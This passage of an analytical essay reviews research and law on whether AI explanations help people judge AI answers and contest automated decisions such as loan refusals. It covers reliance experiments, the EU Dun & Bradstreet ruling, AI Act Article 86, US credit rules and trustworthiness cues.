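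The best explanation may also depend on how often the AI is right. Palod and colleagues had the AI answer half of the problems wrongly so that blind trust would lead to many mistakes. If it were right 90% of the time, and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, those who saw the trace would judge 72% of answers correctly, compared with 66% for those who saw both sides. Real users might become more trusting as the AI improved, but a bank should not assume that a design suited to an AI that is wrong half the time is best for a more accurate one.

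The experiment shows most clearly that people are poor judges of which explanations help them. They rated the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the traces. Yet DeepSeek-V3 wrote those arguments after R1 had answered, so they could describe R1's process only by coincidence. People accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't, but their judgements were right less often when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%).

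Having the model argue both sides might still work, because a person who can't solve a problem may recognise a serious objection once they see it. But the objection has to be a good one, because if the model can produce something against every answer, right or wrong, users will learn only to doubt them all. Bansal and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they showed people evidence for the opposite answer.

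### Sources, contradictions and length

A larger experiment gives firmer evidence that one-sided text is persuasive. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Everyone saw answers from an invented chatbot called Theta, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

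| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of people's accuracy on right and wrong answers. Explanations made people agree more often with both kinds of answer. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which is what a good explanation should do.

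When answers came without sources, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more likely. This also explains why nobody did much better than chance. On easier questions, people could have used more of their own knowledge, and an explanation might have reminded them of something relevant.

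Sources probably helped because their information didn't depend on Theta. The researchers checked that all the linked pages were real and relevant, and the pages were mostly accurate even when Theta's answer was wrong. Forty-five participants wrote that they had changed the answer because a source contradicted it. But people clicked on a source for only 22% to 28% of the answers with sources, and some said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. Invented or irrelevant links could therefore make a chatbot's answers seem more credible to people who don't click on them.

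Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that Brazil had more than two-thirds of South America's population, but gave the populations as 213 million and 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. This is encouraging, because readers can spot a contradiction without outside knowledge. But only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained one, so something else about those three questions might account for the result. A better language model will also contradict itself less often, and its remaining wrong answers will be harder to catch this way.

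A model's explanations can fail to convey useful information the model has about how reliable its answers are. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People who read the standard explanations for multiple-choice questions generally overestimated this. Given one right answer and one wrong answer at random, they would have rated the right one higher only about 59% or 60% of the time, where 50% is chance. The probability the model itself assigned to each answer would have been higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time.

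Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording and length of the explanations. Long explanations made people more confident in an answer than short ones did, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People also responded to phrases such as "I am not sure". The researchers calculated that if these phrases had matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates would have been closer to the truth and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

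However, the participants' own answers would not have improved, probably because most of them lacked the knowledge to work out the right ones. The experiment also used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which are now old. Newer models may express uncertainty better, but people probably still mistake length for quality.

### Text that gives users something to check

Research on sources and grounded explanations, which tie an answer to specific evidence, supports the idea that text helps when it gives people something to check. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI agents. Each team first gave its own answer, then saw two agents' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and could change its answer.

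The researchers measured 57 features of the explanations, such as length and use of quotations, to find which predicted whether the AI was right and which predicted whether people chose its answer. Reference to specific evidence, such as a clue in the question, was the only feature among the best predictors of both. Explanations that referred to such evidence helped people abandon wrong answers 12% more often. Players could compare these explanations with the question without knowing anything about how the AI worked.

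Confidence scores were much less useful. When teams used them to choose an answer, the answer was right only 52% of the time, partly because 90% confidence from one agent did not mean the same as 90% from another.

Gor and colleagues observed games and did not assign explanations at random, so agents that cited clues may also have been better in other ways. Teams gave agreement between the agents as the reason for 55% of their revised answers, their own knowledge for 35%, and explanations for only 4%. They got 82% of their final answers right, up from 43% before they saw the AI's suggestions, but they were experts and kept finding out which agents had been right.

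In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested notes about where an answer came from. Participants compared two answers to the same question, one of which the researchers had made worse by giving the model poor material or none. Participants picked the better answer as more trustworthy in 84 of 300 comparisons without notes and in 165 with them. But the notes on the worse answers included statements such as "The response has no traceable origin", which comes close to telling people which answer to choose. Only 21 people took part, and some still preferred the worse answer because it was clearer or more practical.

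Both experiments fit Fok and Weld's rule about verification. The bank's chatbot could follow this rule by quoting the lines of the bank statement that show the three missed payments. The officer could check the dates and notice if one of the payments was somebody else's. A paragraph about the applicant's "concerning financial pattern" would give her nothing to check, even if it described the model's computation accurately. The quoted lines would help her find errors in the records, but not bad predictions.

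Checking also has to be quick enough for people to do it. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that splits a chatbot's answer about scientific papers into separate claims and matches each one with evidence from the papers. It also marks unsupported claims and findings that the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers used it to edit text written by a language model, and did a similar task with a tool that gave ordinary citations. They trusted the model less with the more detailed tool, but they did not edit its text significantly more.

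Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to time pressure and a cluttered screen. It illustrates the difference between trust and reliance, because the researchers had become more suspicious but still found it easier to keep the text than to rewrite it. Leaving correct sentences alone is also not a mistake, and a small change in the amount of editing might have been hard to detect with 26 people.

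In everyday use, chatbots rarely give people evidence they can inspect. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed about 489,000 chatbot answers. Among those that made a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% appealed to an outside authority, such as "research" or "experts", but only 1.33% contained a web address. The study's software sometimes mistook other phrases for appeals to authority. Correcting for this would lower the 31.9% to about 21%, which is still some 16 times the share with a web address.

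Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 29% of these exchanges. They did so more often after appeals to authority than after other answers, which suggests that such language doesn't simply silence people. But they also did so more often after answers with links, perhaps because links tend to appear in conversations where people already care about evidence. The records can't settle this because they don't show who clicked a link or looked something up elsewhere, and they may omit some sources that users saw on the screen.

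## Accountability and whether explanations let people contest decisions

A chatbot can give a loan officer a new reason every time she questions a refusal, but nobody can fine or dismiss it if the reasons are bad. A person or an organisation has to answer for a wrong refusal. Supporters of explanations hope they will also help hold those responsible to account, by letting people see why a decision went against them and challenge it.

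### What accountability consists of

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens gave a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. When a bank refuses a loan, the bank is the actor, and the forum might be an ombudsman, a regulator or a court.

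An explanation of the refusal covers only one part of this relationship:

| Part of the relationship | What the applicant needs to know | Does an explanation of the refusal provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who has to answer | Whether the bank or its software supplier is responsible | No |
| An account of the decision | Why the application failed | Yes, if it is accurate |
| Someone who can question and judge the decision | Where to appeal, and whether the reviewer can examine the software | No |
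| Consequences | Whether a successful challenge would reverse the refusal or lead to a penalty | No |

The account matters because an ombudsman can hardly judge a refusal given without reasons. But a bank could explain every refusal in detail and still ignore every complaint. The process-based explanations the ICO describes, which cover how an organisation governs its system, could fill in some of the other rows.

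The loan officer may also have to answer to her manager or the applicant for the refusal, and the bars on her screen could make her position worse. If the refusal is wrong, the bank can say that she saw the reasons and could have overruled the software. That would be fair only if the bars gave her a realistic chance of noticing the error, which the experiments on reliance make doubtful.

### A refused phone contract

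The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what a company has to explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found her credit insufficient. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to provide it.

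D&B had given her a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected any further information. An Austrian court ruled against D&B in October 2019, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because it thought D&B had told her enough.

CK challenged this refusal, and the Vienna court that heard her case noticed that the information D&B had given her showed very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had found her unable to afford €10 a month. A court-appointed expert thought she should receive the data that D&B had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value D&B gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted D&B to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers,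 so that she could check all this.

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" means that D&B owes her what ISO/IEC calls a rationale, not just a justification, which might have played no part in the decision. She must be able to understand which of her personal data D&B used, even if the calculation is complicated. The judges reasoned that the right exists because the GDPR lets people contest automated decisions, and they can't do this properly without knowing the reasons.

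The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that a company cannot meet its duty just by handing over a complex mathematical formula or describing every step of the process, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The lender's two-input formula might pass this test, since an applicant could calculate his own score from it, but a file of a million weights would not, even though it would describe the procedure completely.

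Instead, the judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which fits a little awkwardly with the requirement to explain the procedure, because a counterfactual can be true without describing how the software works. A company could also choose the counterfactual least likely to cause trouble. However, the Court refers to changes in the data "taken into account", so a single hand-picked example probably wouldn't be enough.

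### Who gets to see a trade secret

The Court also held that if a company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow this, because the authority or court must weigh the interests case by case.

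Unlike an explanation, this procedure lets an authority or a court examine the evidence itself. It also means that CK may never see enough to check the explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether she must be able to check it, and the judgment does not require this. If D&B gave her a false but plausible account, she would depend on an authority or a court to find out.

The judgment came more than five years after the Austrian ruling that CK was trying to enforce. Few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for that long, so most false or useless explanations will probably go unchallenged.

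### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The right that CK relied on covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case, *SCHUFA*, the Court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws heavily on it. But if a loan officer considers the software's recommendation along with other evidence and decides for herself, the applicant may have no right to an explanation under these rules.

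The EU's AI Act covers more of these cases. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 86* lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring and recruitment. The right does not cover systems used in critical infrastructure.

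The duty to explain the system's role could be valuable because an applicant would learn whether the officer simply accepted the score or had her own reasons. A chart of the model's inputs wouldn't show this.

It is less clear when people will be able to use this right. The Sozialministerium (2025), Austria's social affairs ministry, told consumers that it would apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act and postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring. The amendment does not postpone Article 86, which formally still applies from 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The right therefore seems to exist in law already but to have little or nothing to apply to until December 2027.

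Even after the postponed rules start to apply, the Article 86 right to an explanation may not cover older software. If a high-risk system was already on the market or in use before then, the amended Act binds its operators only if its design later changes significantly. Read literally, this means a bank could use unchanged software from 2026 to refuse someone in 2028 and owe them no explanation under Article 86. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

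The article also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that this condition and the restriction to high-risk systems may limit the article's practical effect.

### What consumer groups want from explanations

The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for Article 86 and makes the fullest case for it in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It argues that people who don't know how a company reached a decision cannot detect mistakes or discrimination, and so cannot seek redress. The AI Act separately allows people to complain to a market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act in each country. BEUC wants official guidelines to connect the two rights, so that a person can first get an explanation and then complain if it suggests a breach.

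BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain. These proposals seem sensible. A right to request an explanation is of little use to people who don't suspect anything went wrong.

BEUC expects explanations to reveal whether a deployer used biased data, failed to validate its system or lacked effective human oversight. An attribution or counterfactual for a single refusal couldn't reveal any of this. BEUC's argument holds only if "explanation" includes facts about how the organisation built, tested and supervised the system, and Article 86 doesn't clearly require such facts.

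BEUC also argues that companies will avoid discriminatory criteria if they may have to disclose them. That is plausible for a criterion such as sex, which anyone would recognise as discriminatory, but less so for a university or a postcode, because applicants may not realise that these can be proxies for protected characteristics.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before machine learning became common. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

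The official commentary on Regulation B adds that if a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must be factors the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The American rules therefore require a rationale, as the Court of Justice does, but a less detailed one. A lender can write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant had lived at his address for too short a time, or why that matters. According to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

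The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator responsible for these rules, issued two circulars on how they apply to AI. Circular 2022-03 said that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even if they use complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) said that lenders may not rely on the checklist of common reasons in the CFPB's sample forms if the real reason isn't on it. For example, a lender whose algorithm refused someone because of his profession could not just tick "insufficient income".

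The CFPB has withdrawn both documents. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the first as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, and the second is among the 67 documents in Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025). The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawals are not necessarily final. In *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, Liput (2026), a mortgage-industry executive, refers to a new "Circular 2026-03" that sounds much like Circular 2022-03, but the number may be a mistake.

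Withdrawing guidance does not repeal the rules it interprets, so lenders that use AI still have to give specific reasons. But they no longer have the regulator's account of what this means for complex models, which applicants could also have quoted in a complaint.

Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that since 21 July 2026 the regulation has expressly excluded the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking rule could count as discrimination because of its effect on a group. If an American lender's treatment of student loans led it to wrongly refuse one group more often, it could still send those applicants accurate notices giving their debts as the reason. The applicants could no longer use the effects test under Regulation B to hold the lender responsible for the difference.

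### When the explainer wants the decision to stand

Developers who use an explanation to find a bug want it to be accurate, but a bank explaining a refusal to an applicant may have other priorities. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) base their argument on this difference in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They call a context adversarial if the people who give and receive an explanation have opposing interests, and they think that most situations in which the law requires explanations are adversarial.

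Opposing interests matter more when a decision has no single correct explanation, because a court can't then expose every alternative as a lie. Explanation methods often disagree, and their results also depend on settings such as the baseline. Bordt and colleagues argue that the explainer can therefore choose whichever of many defensible explanations suits it. It doesn't need to falsify anything, and the recipient has no grounds for calling the choice wrong.

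The commentary on Regulation B shows how this could happen. It accepts two ways of choosing the principal reasons from a scoring system. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. Take the applicant who earns £30,000, has missed three payments and scores −3 under the lender's formula. Suppose that the people who only just pass earn £45,000 on average and have also missed three payments:

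| | Points for income | Points for missed payments | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 6 | −9 | |
| Average for all applicants | 8 | −3 | |
| Gap | −2 | −6 | Missed payments |
| Average for applicants who only just passed | 9 | −9 | |
| Gap | −3 | 0 | Income |

Two methods of explaining a bank's refusal can give different reasons, missed payments or income, even though both use correct arithmetic on the real formula. If the notice cites missed payments, the applicant might check his record and find that one of them was the bank's mistake. If it cites income, he will probably accept the refusal, since he knows what he earns. A bank that wanted fewer disputes would have a reason to prefer the method that cites income.

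Bordt and colleagues conclude that post hoc explanations cannot achieve the aims of such laws, and that lawmakers should state their goals and consider other ways to meet them. Their argument is strong where the explainer can freely choose how to produce an explanation. A regulator could limit that choice by requiring every lender to use the same method and baseline, or by requiring each lender to commit to one before it sees any applications. Lenders could then no longer pick the most convenient explanation in each case, though a lender that chose its own method could still favour one that tends to cause few disputes.

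The two sides' interests also overlap to some extent. The bank loses money when it refuses someone who would have repaid, so it has a reason to correct such errors. That reason is weak for a small loan, where handling the complaint may cost more than the loan would earn.

### Reasons that nobody outside can check

Bordt and colleagues' argument holds even if explainers are honest. Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) consider dishonest explainers in *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem*. They compare an online service with a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away for a discriminatory reason but blames something acceptable, such as the person's clothes. The customer sees only the refusal and the stated reason, which are consistent with each other.

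A remote service that gives a single explanation for a decision can always hide its real reason. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant because of his ethnicity. Some other rule that uses only legitimate inputs would also refuse him, such as one that requires an income above £31,000. The lender can explain the refusal as if it had used that rule, and the applicant cannot tell this lender from one that really does apply an income requirement.

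Two applicants who compare their explanations might catch the lie. If the lender blames one man's income of £30,000 but approves someone else with the same income and the same payment record, the stated reason can't be the whole story. Le Merrer and Trédan find that the chance of spotting such a contradiction is low in practice. To see why, suppose that one in every 1,000 pairs of applicants would reveal one:

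| Applicants who compare explanations | Pairs | Contradictions they can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 4,950 | About 5 |

A few friends comparing their explanations would almost certainly find no contradictions, while a consumer group that collected 100 cases would probably find several. Pooling complaints helps so much because the number of pairs to compare grows much faster than the number of people. A careful liar could still keep its explanations consistent, and then only someone with access to the software could expose it.

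Le Merrer and Trédan worry about explanations that match the decision but not its cause, whereas the information D&B gave CK did not even match the decision. She could see the mismatch without comparing her information with anyone else's, but it still took a court to make D&B explain it.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* warns that explanations can create an illusion of accountability. A loan applicant who gets a letter listing the reasons for his refusal may feel that the bank is accountable to him, even though nobody there reviewed the decision and he has nowhere to appeal. A loan officer may likewise assume that someone checks the reasons her software displays. Displaying reasons costs a provider much less than staffing an appeals office, so it is weak evidence that anyone will correct mistakes.

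### Correcting errors of fact

Supporters can reply that an incomplete reason can still be useful. An applicant who can prove that one of the missed payments was the bank's error can challenge the refusal, whatever other factors the software used, and nobody needs to measure the explanation's faithfulness first.

The customer could also find the mistake by asking for all the data the bank holds about him. The Court of Justice treats this as a separate right in CK's case, since the GDPR lets people see their data and check that it is correct without any explanation of a decision. But a bank may hold hundreds of entries about a customer, and a reason helps him decide which to check first. The errors that did him the most harm are likely to be among the factors that lowered his score the most. The lender that cited income instead would have sent him to the wrong entry.

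Finding the mistake helps only if someone has to correct it. According to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), when a lender refuses an American borrower after reviewing her rental history, her rights depend on how the lender obtained the record. If a credit bureau supplied it, she can dispute the entry and the bureau has to investigate. If the lender collected the information itself, the same reason may be much less useful to her in contesting the refusal.

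Stated reasons can be useful even when they are false, because the lender can be held to them later. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant because of his postcode but cites missed payments. If he clears his record and applies again, the lender must either approve him or find a new reason, and a second refusal would give a regulator something to investigate. Similarly, the mismatch between CK's good score and her refusal helped to persuade the Vienna court that something was wrong. This seems to be the best answer to Le Merrer and Trédan. One explanation cannot show an applicant that a lender is honest, but a series of recorded explanations makes lying riskier if some forum can examine them and punish false statements.

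The reasons for a decision are less useful to people whose data are correct. To argue that the software gives missed payments too much weight, a loan applicant would need evidence about how often people like him repay, which probably only the lender has.

### Explanations, human oversight and appeals

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) studied how the parts of accountability affect whether people see a decision as fair. They presented 267 people with a loan approval scenario and varied whether the stakes were high or low and whether the process included explanations, human oversight and a chance to contest the decision. Participants rated how fairly the lender informs applicants (informational fairness) and how fairly it makes decisions (procedural fairness).

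| What the researchers varied | Effect on perceived fairness |
|---|---|
| Explanations | Raised informational fairness |
| Chance to contest the decision | Raised procedural fairness |
| Human oversight | No evidence of an effect |

Both kinds of fairness contributed to how fair people thought the process was overall. The researchers found no sign that a good explanation made an appeal count for more, or the reverse. This suggests that people see explanations and appeals as different things, and that a bank can't expect better explanations to satisfy customers who want someone to reconsider their case.

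The result for human oversight supports only limited conclusions, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect and participants may have doubted that a supervisor would ever look at their application. Participants' explanations of their views also revealed some tensions. They wanted to understand the decision without reading too much, and human involvement could slow the process. They also wanted the lender to consider personal circumstances while treating everyone consistently.

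These ratings are opinions about an imagined loan, so they don't show whether explanations or appeals corrected any mistakes. A bank could presumably earn higher ratings by offering an appeal that almost never succeeds. An applicant or loan officer could better judge whether the appeal is genuine from the share of appeals that succeed, how long they take and whether the reviewer can reverse the software's decision.

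The bank could also ask the reviewer to decide before seeing the software's answer or its reasons, so that the software's refusal doesn't anchor the reviewer's judgment.

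## Warnings, accuracy figures and labels as alternatives

An appeal can help a loan applicant only after the bank has wrongly refused him. Critics of explanations would rather help the loan officer avoid the mistake. They would tell her how often the software is wrong and which cases it handles badly, or have an independent body test it and award a label. But this information helps only if users take it in and act on it, and they did not do so with many explanations.

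### Warning people about a system's limits

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested warnings on 418 people in the UK, whom they recruited to reflect the population by sex, age and region. Each person judged 15 predictions by an AI that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Beside each photograph, everyone saw the same panel:

- a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma
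- a reliability score from 0 to 100, based on how closely the case resembled those the AI had learned from
- a saliency map, with an expert's outline of the lesion

Since everyone saw the saliency maps, the experiment can't show whether they helped. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five sets of 15 cases, which differed in how well the AI did, and one of five introductions:

| Introduction | What it added to the basic description of the AI |
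|---|---|
| Low information | Nothing |
| Positive examples | Two predictions in which the AI was confident |
| Negative examples | Two predictions in which it was unconfident |
| Full disclosure | One prediction of each kind |
| Limitations | One of each kind, plus a warning that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph slightly could change the prediction a lot |

Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction and how trustworthy and accurate they thought it was. They also filled in a general questionnaire about their trust in the AI. To measure calibration, the researchers calculated how far participants' ratings were from six benchmarks, such as the share of the 15 predictions that were correct.

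The examples made little difference, whether they showed the AI at its best or its worst. Only the introduction about limitations had a fairly consistent effect on calibration, and only on the case-by-case ratings. Compared with the low-information group, it made a significant difference on three of the six benchmarks for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. On the general questionnaire, the differences between groups disappeared once the researchers allowed for factors such as people's general willingness to trust AI.

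Even this limited result is weak evidence for warnings. The limitations group also saw two examples that the low-information group didn't, so the examples may have contributed. The full-disclosure group is a better comparison because it saw the same kinds of example without the warning, and its results did not differ significantly from the limitations group's.

The people who read about the AI's limitations also trusted its predictions more than the low-information group, with average ratings of about 73 and 67 out of 100. Higher trust can be better calibrated if people would otherwise trust a system too little, but this result would surprise a user who expects a warning to make people more cautious.

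Ventura and colleagues also measured calibration on people's average ratings, which can't show whether they knew which predictions to trust. Suppose the AI is right in 12 of 15 cases, or 80%, and three people rate their trust as follows:

| | Rating when the AI is right (12 cases) | Rating when it is wrong (3 cases) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Second person | 95 | 20 | 80 |
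| Third person | 75 | 100 | 80 |

All three are perfectly calibrated on average, but only the second would catch the AI's mistakes, and the third trusts the AI most when it is wrong.

A warning is more likely to help with individual cases if users can tell which ones it applies to. Imagine a tool that is right on 90% of clear photographs but only 50% of blurred ones, and a doctor who is right 70% of the time on either kind. In 100 cases, 20 of them blurred, she would make these decisions:

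| What the doctor does | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Always follows the tool | 82 |
| Follows it on clear photographs and uses her own judgement on blurred ones | 86 |
| Follows it on half of the cases, chosen at random | 76 |

A warning that the tool does badly on blurred photographs would let her choose the second approach. A warning only that "AI can make mistakes" might make her generally suspicious and move her closer to the third. The warning in the experiment was more specific, but participants couldn't rotate or brighten the images to find out which predictions were fragile.

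### What people learn from experience

Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases, although they had expected users to correct their first impressions as they got to know the system. Supporters of warnings might expect the same. The researchers could not get their statistical models of calibration over time to work, so they may have missed a small improvement.

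Participants were unlikely to learn much, because the researchers didn't tell them which predictions were right. They had only the panel and a short lesson on recognising melanoma, without the regular feedback that people got in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. A loan officer similarly lacks regular feedback on which predictions were right.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the set of cases people saw mattered more than what they had been told. Their figures support this less clearly than it first appears. The table shows how much of the variation between people each factor explained:

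| | Ratings: cases seen | Ratings: added by introduction | Calibration: cases seen | Calibration: added by introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case trust | 6.4% | 5.4% | 30.6% | 3.2% |
| Estimated accuracy | 6.8% | 5.0% | 33.1% | 3.1% |
| General questionnaire | 0.2% | 2.4% | 12.4% | 1.5% |

People's ratings are a fairer guide to what influenced them than their calibration is. The cases seem far more important than the introductions for calibration, but most of the benchmarks depended on the cases. If two people rate every prediction 70, and the AI is right on 70% of one person's cases and 90% of the other's, the first is perfectly calibrated and the second is 20 points off. The cases would explain that whole difference even though both people gave the same ratings. In the case-by-case judgements, the cases and the introductions affected the ratings about equally, and neither had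 much effect.

The participants also hardly distinguished between trust, trustworthiness and accuracy in their ratings. Trust and trustworthiness correlated at 0.93, and their correlations with estimated accuracy were 0.87 and 0.91. People may reasonably trust predictions they think are accurate. But if they treat all three ratings as the same question, researchers can't tell from a questionnaire whether a warning changed people's attitude to a system or their beliefs about how well it works.

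### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

People may not give much weight to a stated accuracy figure, even though it seems the most direct way to tell a loan officer, for example, how reliable her software is. Ventura and colleagues, summarising earlier experiments, report that the accuracy people observe while using a system often affects their trust and reliance more than the accuracy they are told about. First impressions can also persist.

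A few cases are a poor guide to a system's accuracy. If software is right 80% of the time, an officer who checks 15 of its decisions should expect to find 12 right. But there is about a one-in-three chance that she will find 10 or fewer right, suggesting an accuracy of 67% or less, or 14 or more right, suggesting 93% or more. A test on several thousand applicants would give a much more precise figure.

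She may still have good reasons to prefer her own experience. The provider may have tested the software on applicants from another country, or before a recession, and a precise figure for the wrong population can be misleading. The bank could regularly publish the software's record on its own customers. That record would be as large as a proper test and as relevant as her own experience, but it would take time to collect and would omit most of the people the bank refused.

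She couldn't tell which recommendations to override even from an exact accuracy figure. Separate figures for different kinds of applicants would help more, as would a score for each case. The reliability score in the skin-lesion panel was meant to be a score of this second kind. In one case, a reliability score of 11 was the only reason for caution among the three results, since the melanoma score was 98 and the saliency map largely overlapped the expert's outline. But everyone saw the reliability scores, so the experiment can't show whether they improved anyone's judgement.

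### Signals that a bad system could not afford

Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, offer a way to compare explanations, accuracy figures and labels. They call anything that influences a user's trust a trustworthiness cue, and consider a cue warranted if it meets three conditions:

- **Truthfulness:** the developer uses it without meaning to deceive.
- **Relevance:** it reflects something about the system that matters for trust, such as its ability or the purpose it was built for.
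- **Calibration:** it leads the intended users to judge that quality correctly.

A sleek design fails the second condition because it is unrelated to how well the system works. An explanation can meet the first two conditions and still fail the third, because users who lack the time or knowledge to study it may assume that a system that provides explanations must be good. Liao and Sundar call this the explainability heuristic.

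To discourage deception, they recommend cues that are expensive for developers to display. The idea comes from signalling theory, which biologists and economists use to explain why some signals are honest. A signal is reliable if those who lack the quality it advertises can't afford to send it. Here is how this might work for 100 lending systems, of which 60 work well and 40 don't:

| Cue | Good systems that display it | Bad systems that display it | Chance that a system displaying it is good |
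|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation with every output | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| The developer's own claim of 90% accuracy | 54 | 20 | 73% |
| A label from a strict, independent audit | 42 | 3 | 93% |

The numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies generally. Any developer can run SHAP on a bad model as easily as on a good one, so the loan officer can't judge a model by whether it comes with an explanation. The content of the explanation may be more informative, since explanations of a bad model will sometimes include a silly reason, but the provider can choose a method that makes the reasons look sensible.

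An accuracy figure takes almost no effort to display, and Liao and Sundar rank it as easier to produce than an explanation. That ranking seems a misleading guide to honesty, which depends on how hard it would be for the developer of a bad system to display the same thing. A developer can get a flattering figure by testing on easy cases, but not if the bank chooses the cases and runs the test itself.

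More generally, a cue's expense makes it reliable only if the makers of bad systems find it harder to afford. Liao and Sundar count features that let users customise a system among the expensive cues, but a rich company with a poor model could pay for those features. An audit is informative because bad systems fail it, and an audit that every system passed would be uninformative however much it cost.

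Strict audits can also leave good systems without a label. In the example, 18 of the 60 good systems have none, perhaps because their developers are small companies that can't pay for an audit. A bank that bought only labelled software would reject all 18. Liao and Sundar recognise that expensive cues could put smaller businesses at a disadvantage.

### Different cues for doctors and patients

Liao and Sundar apply their ideas to an imaginary app that suggests diagnoses to patients and sends them to the patients' doctors to check. They estimate how likely each cue is to give each group well-calibrated trust:

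| Cue | Patients | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| The suggested diagnosis | Low | High |
| Figures for accuracy, fairness and robustness | Medium | Medium |
| An explanation of the diagnosis | Low | High |
| Documentation of the data and of how the company oversees the app | High | High |
| Control over which personal data to share | Medium to high | Medium |
| Doctors' ratings of the app's diagnoses | High | Not applicable |

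These are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and some look optimistic. They expect that doctors can assess an explanation analytically, but heat maps restored little of the accuracy that clinicians in Jabbour's trial lost because of a biased model. They also expect patients to gain from seeing that a review board has certified the app, because people sensibly defer to authorities. But in this example the board belongs to the company that makes the app. A company with a bad app could set up a lenient board, so this certificate would be much less informative than an independent body's.

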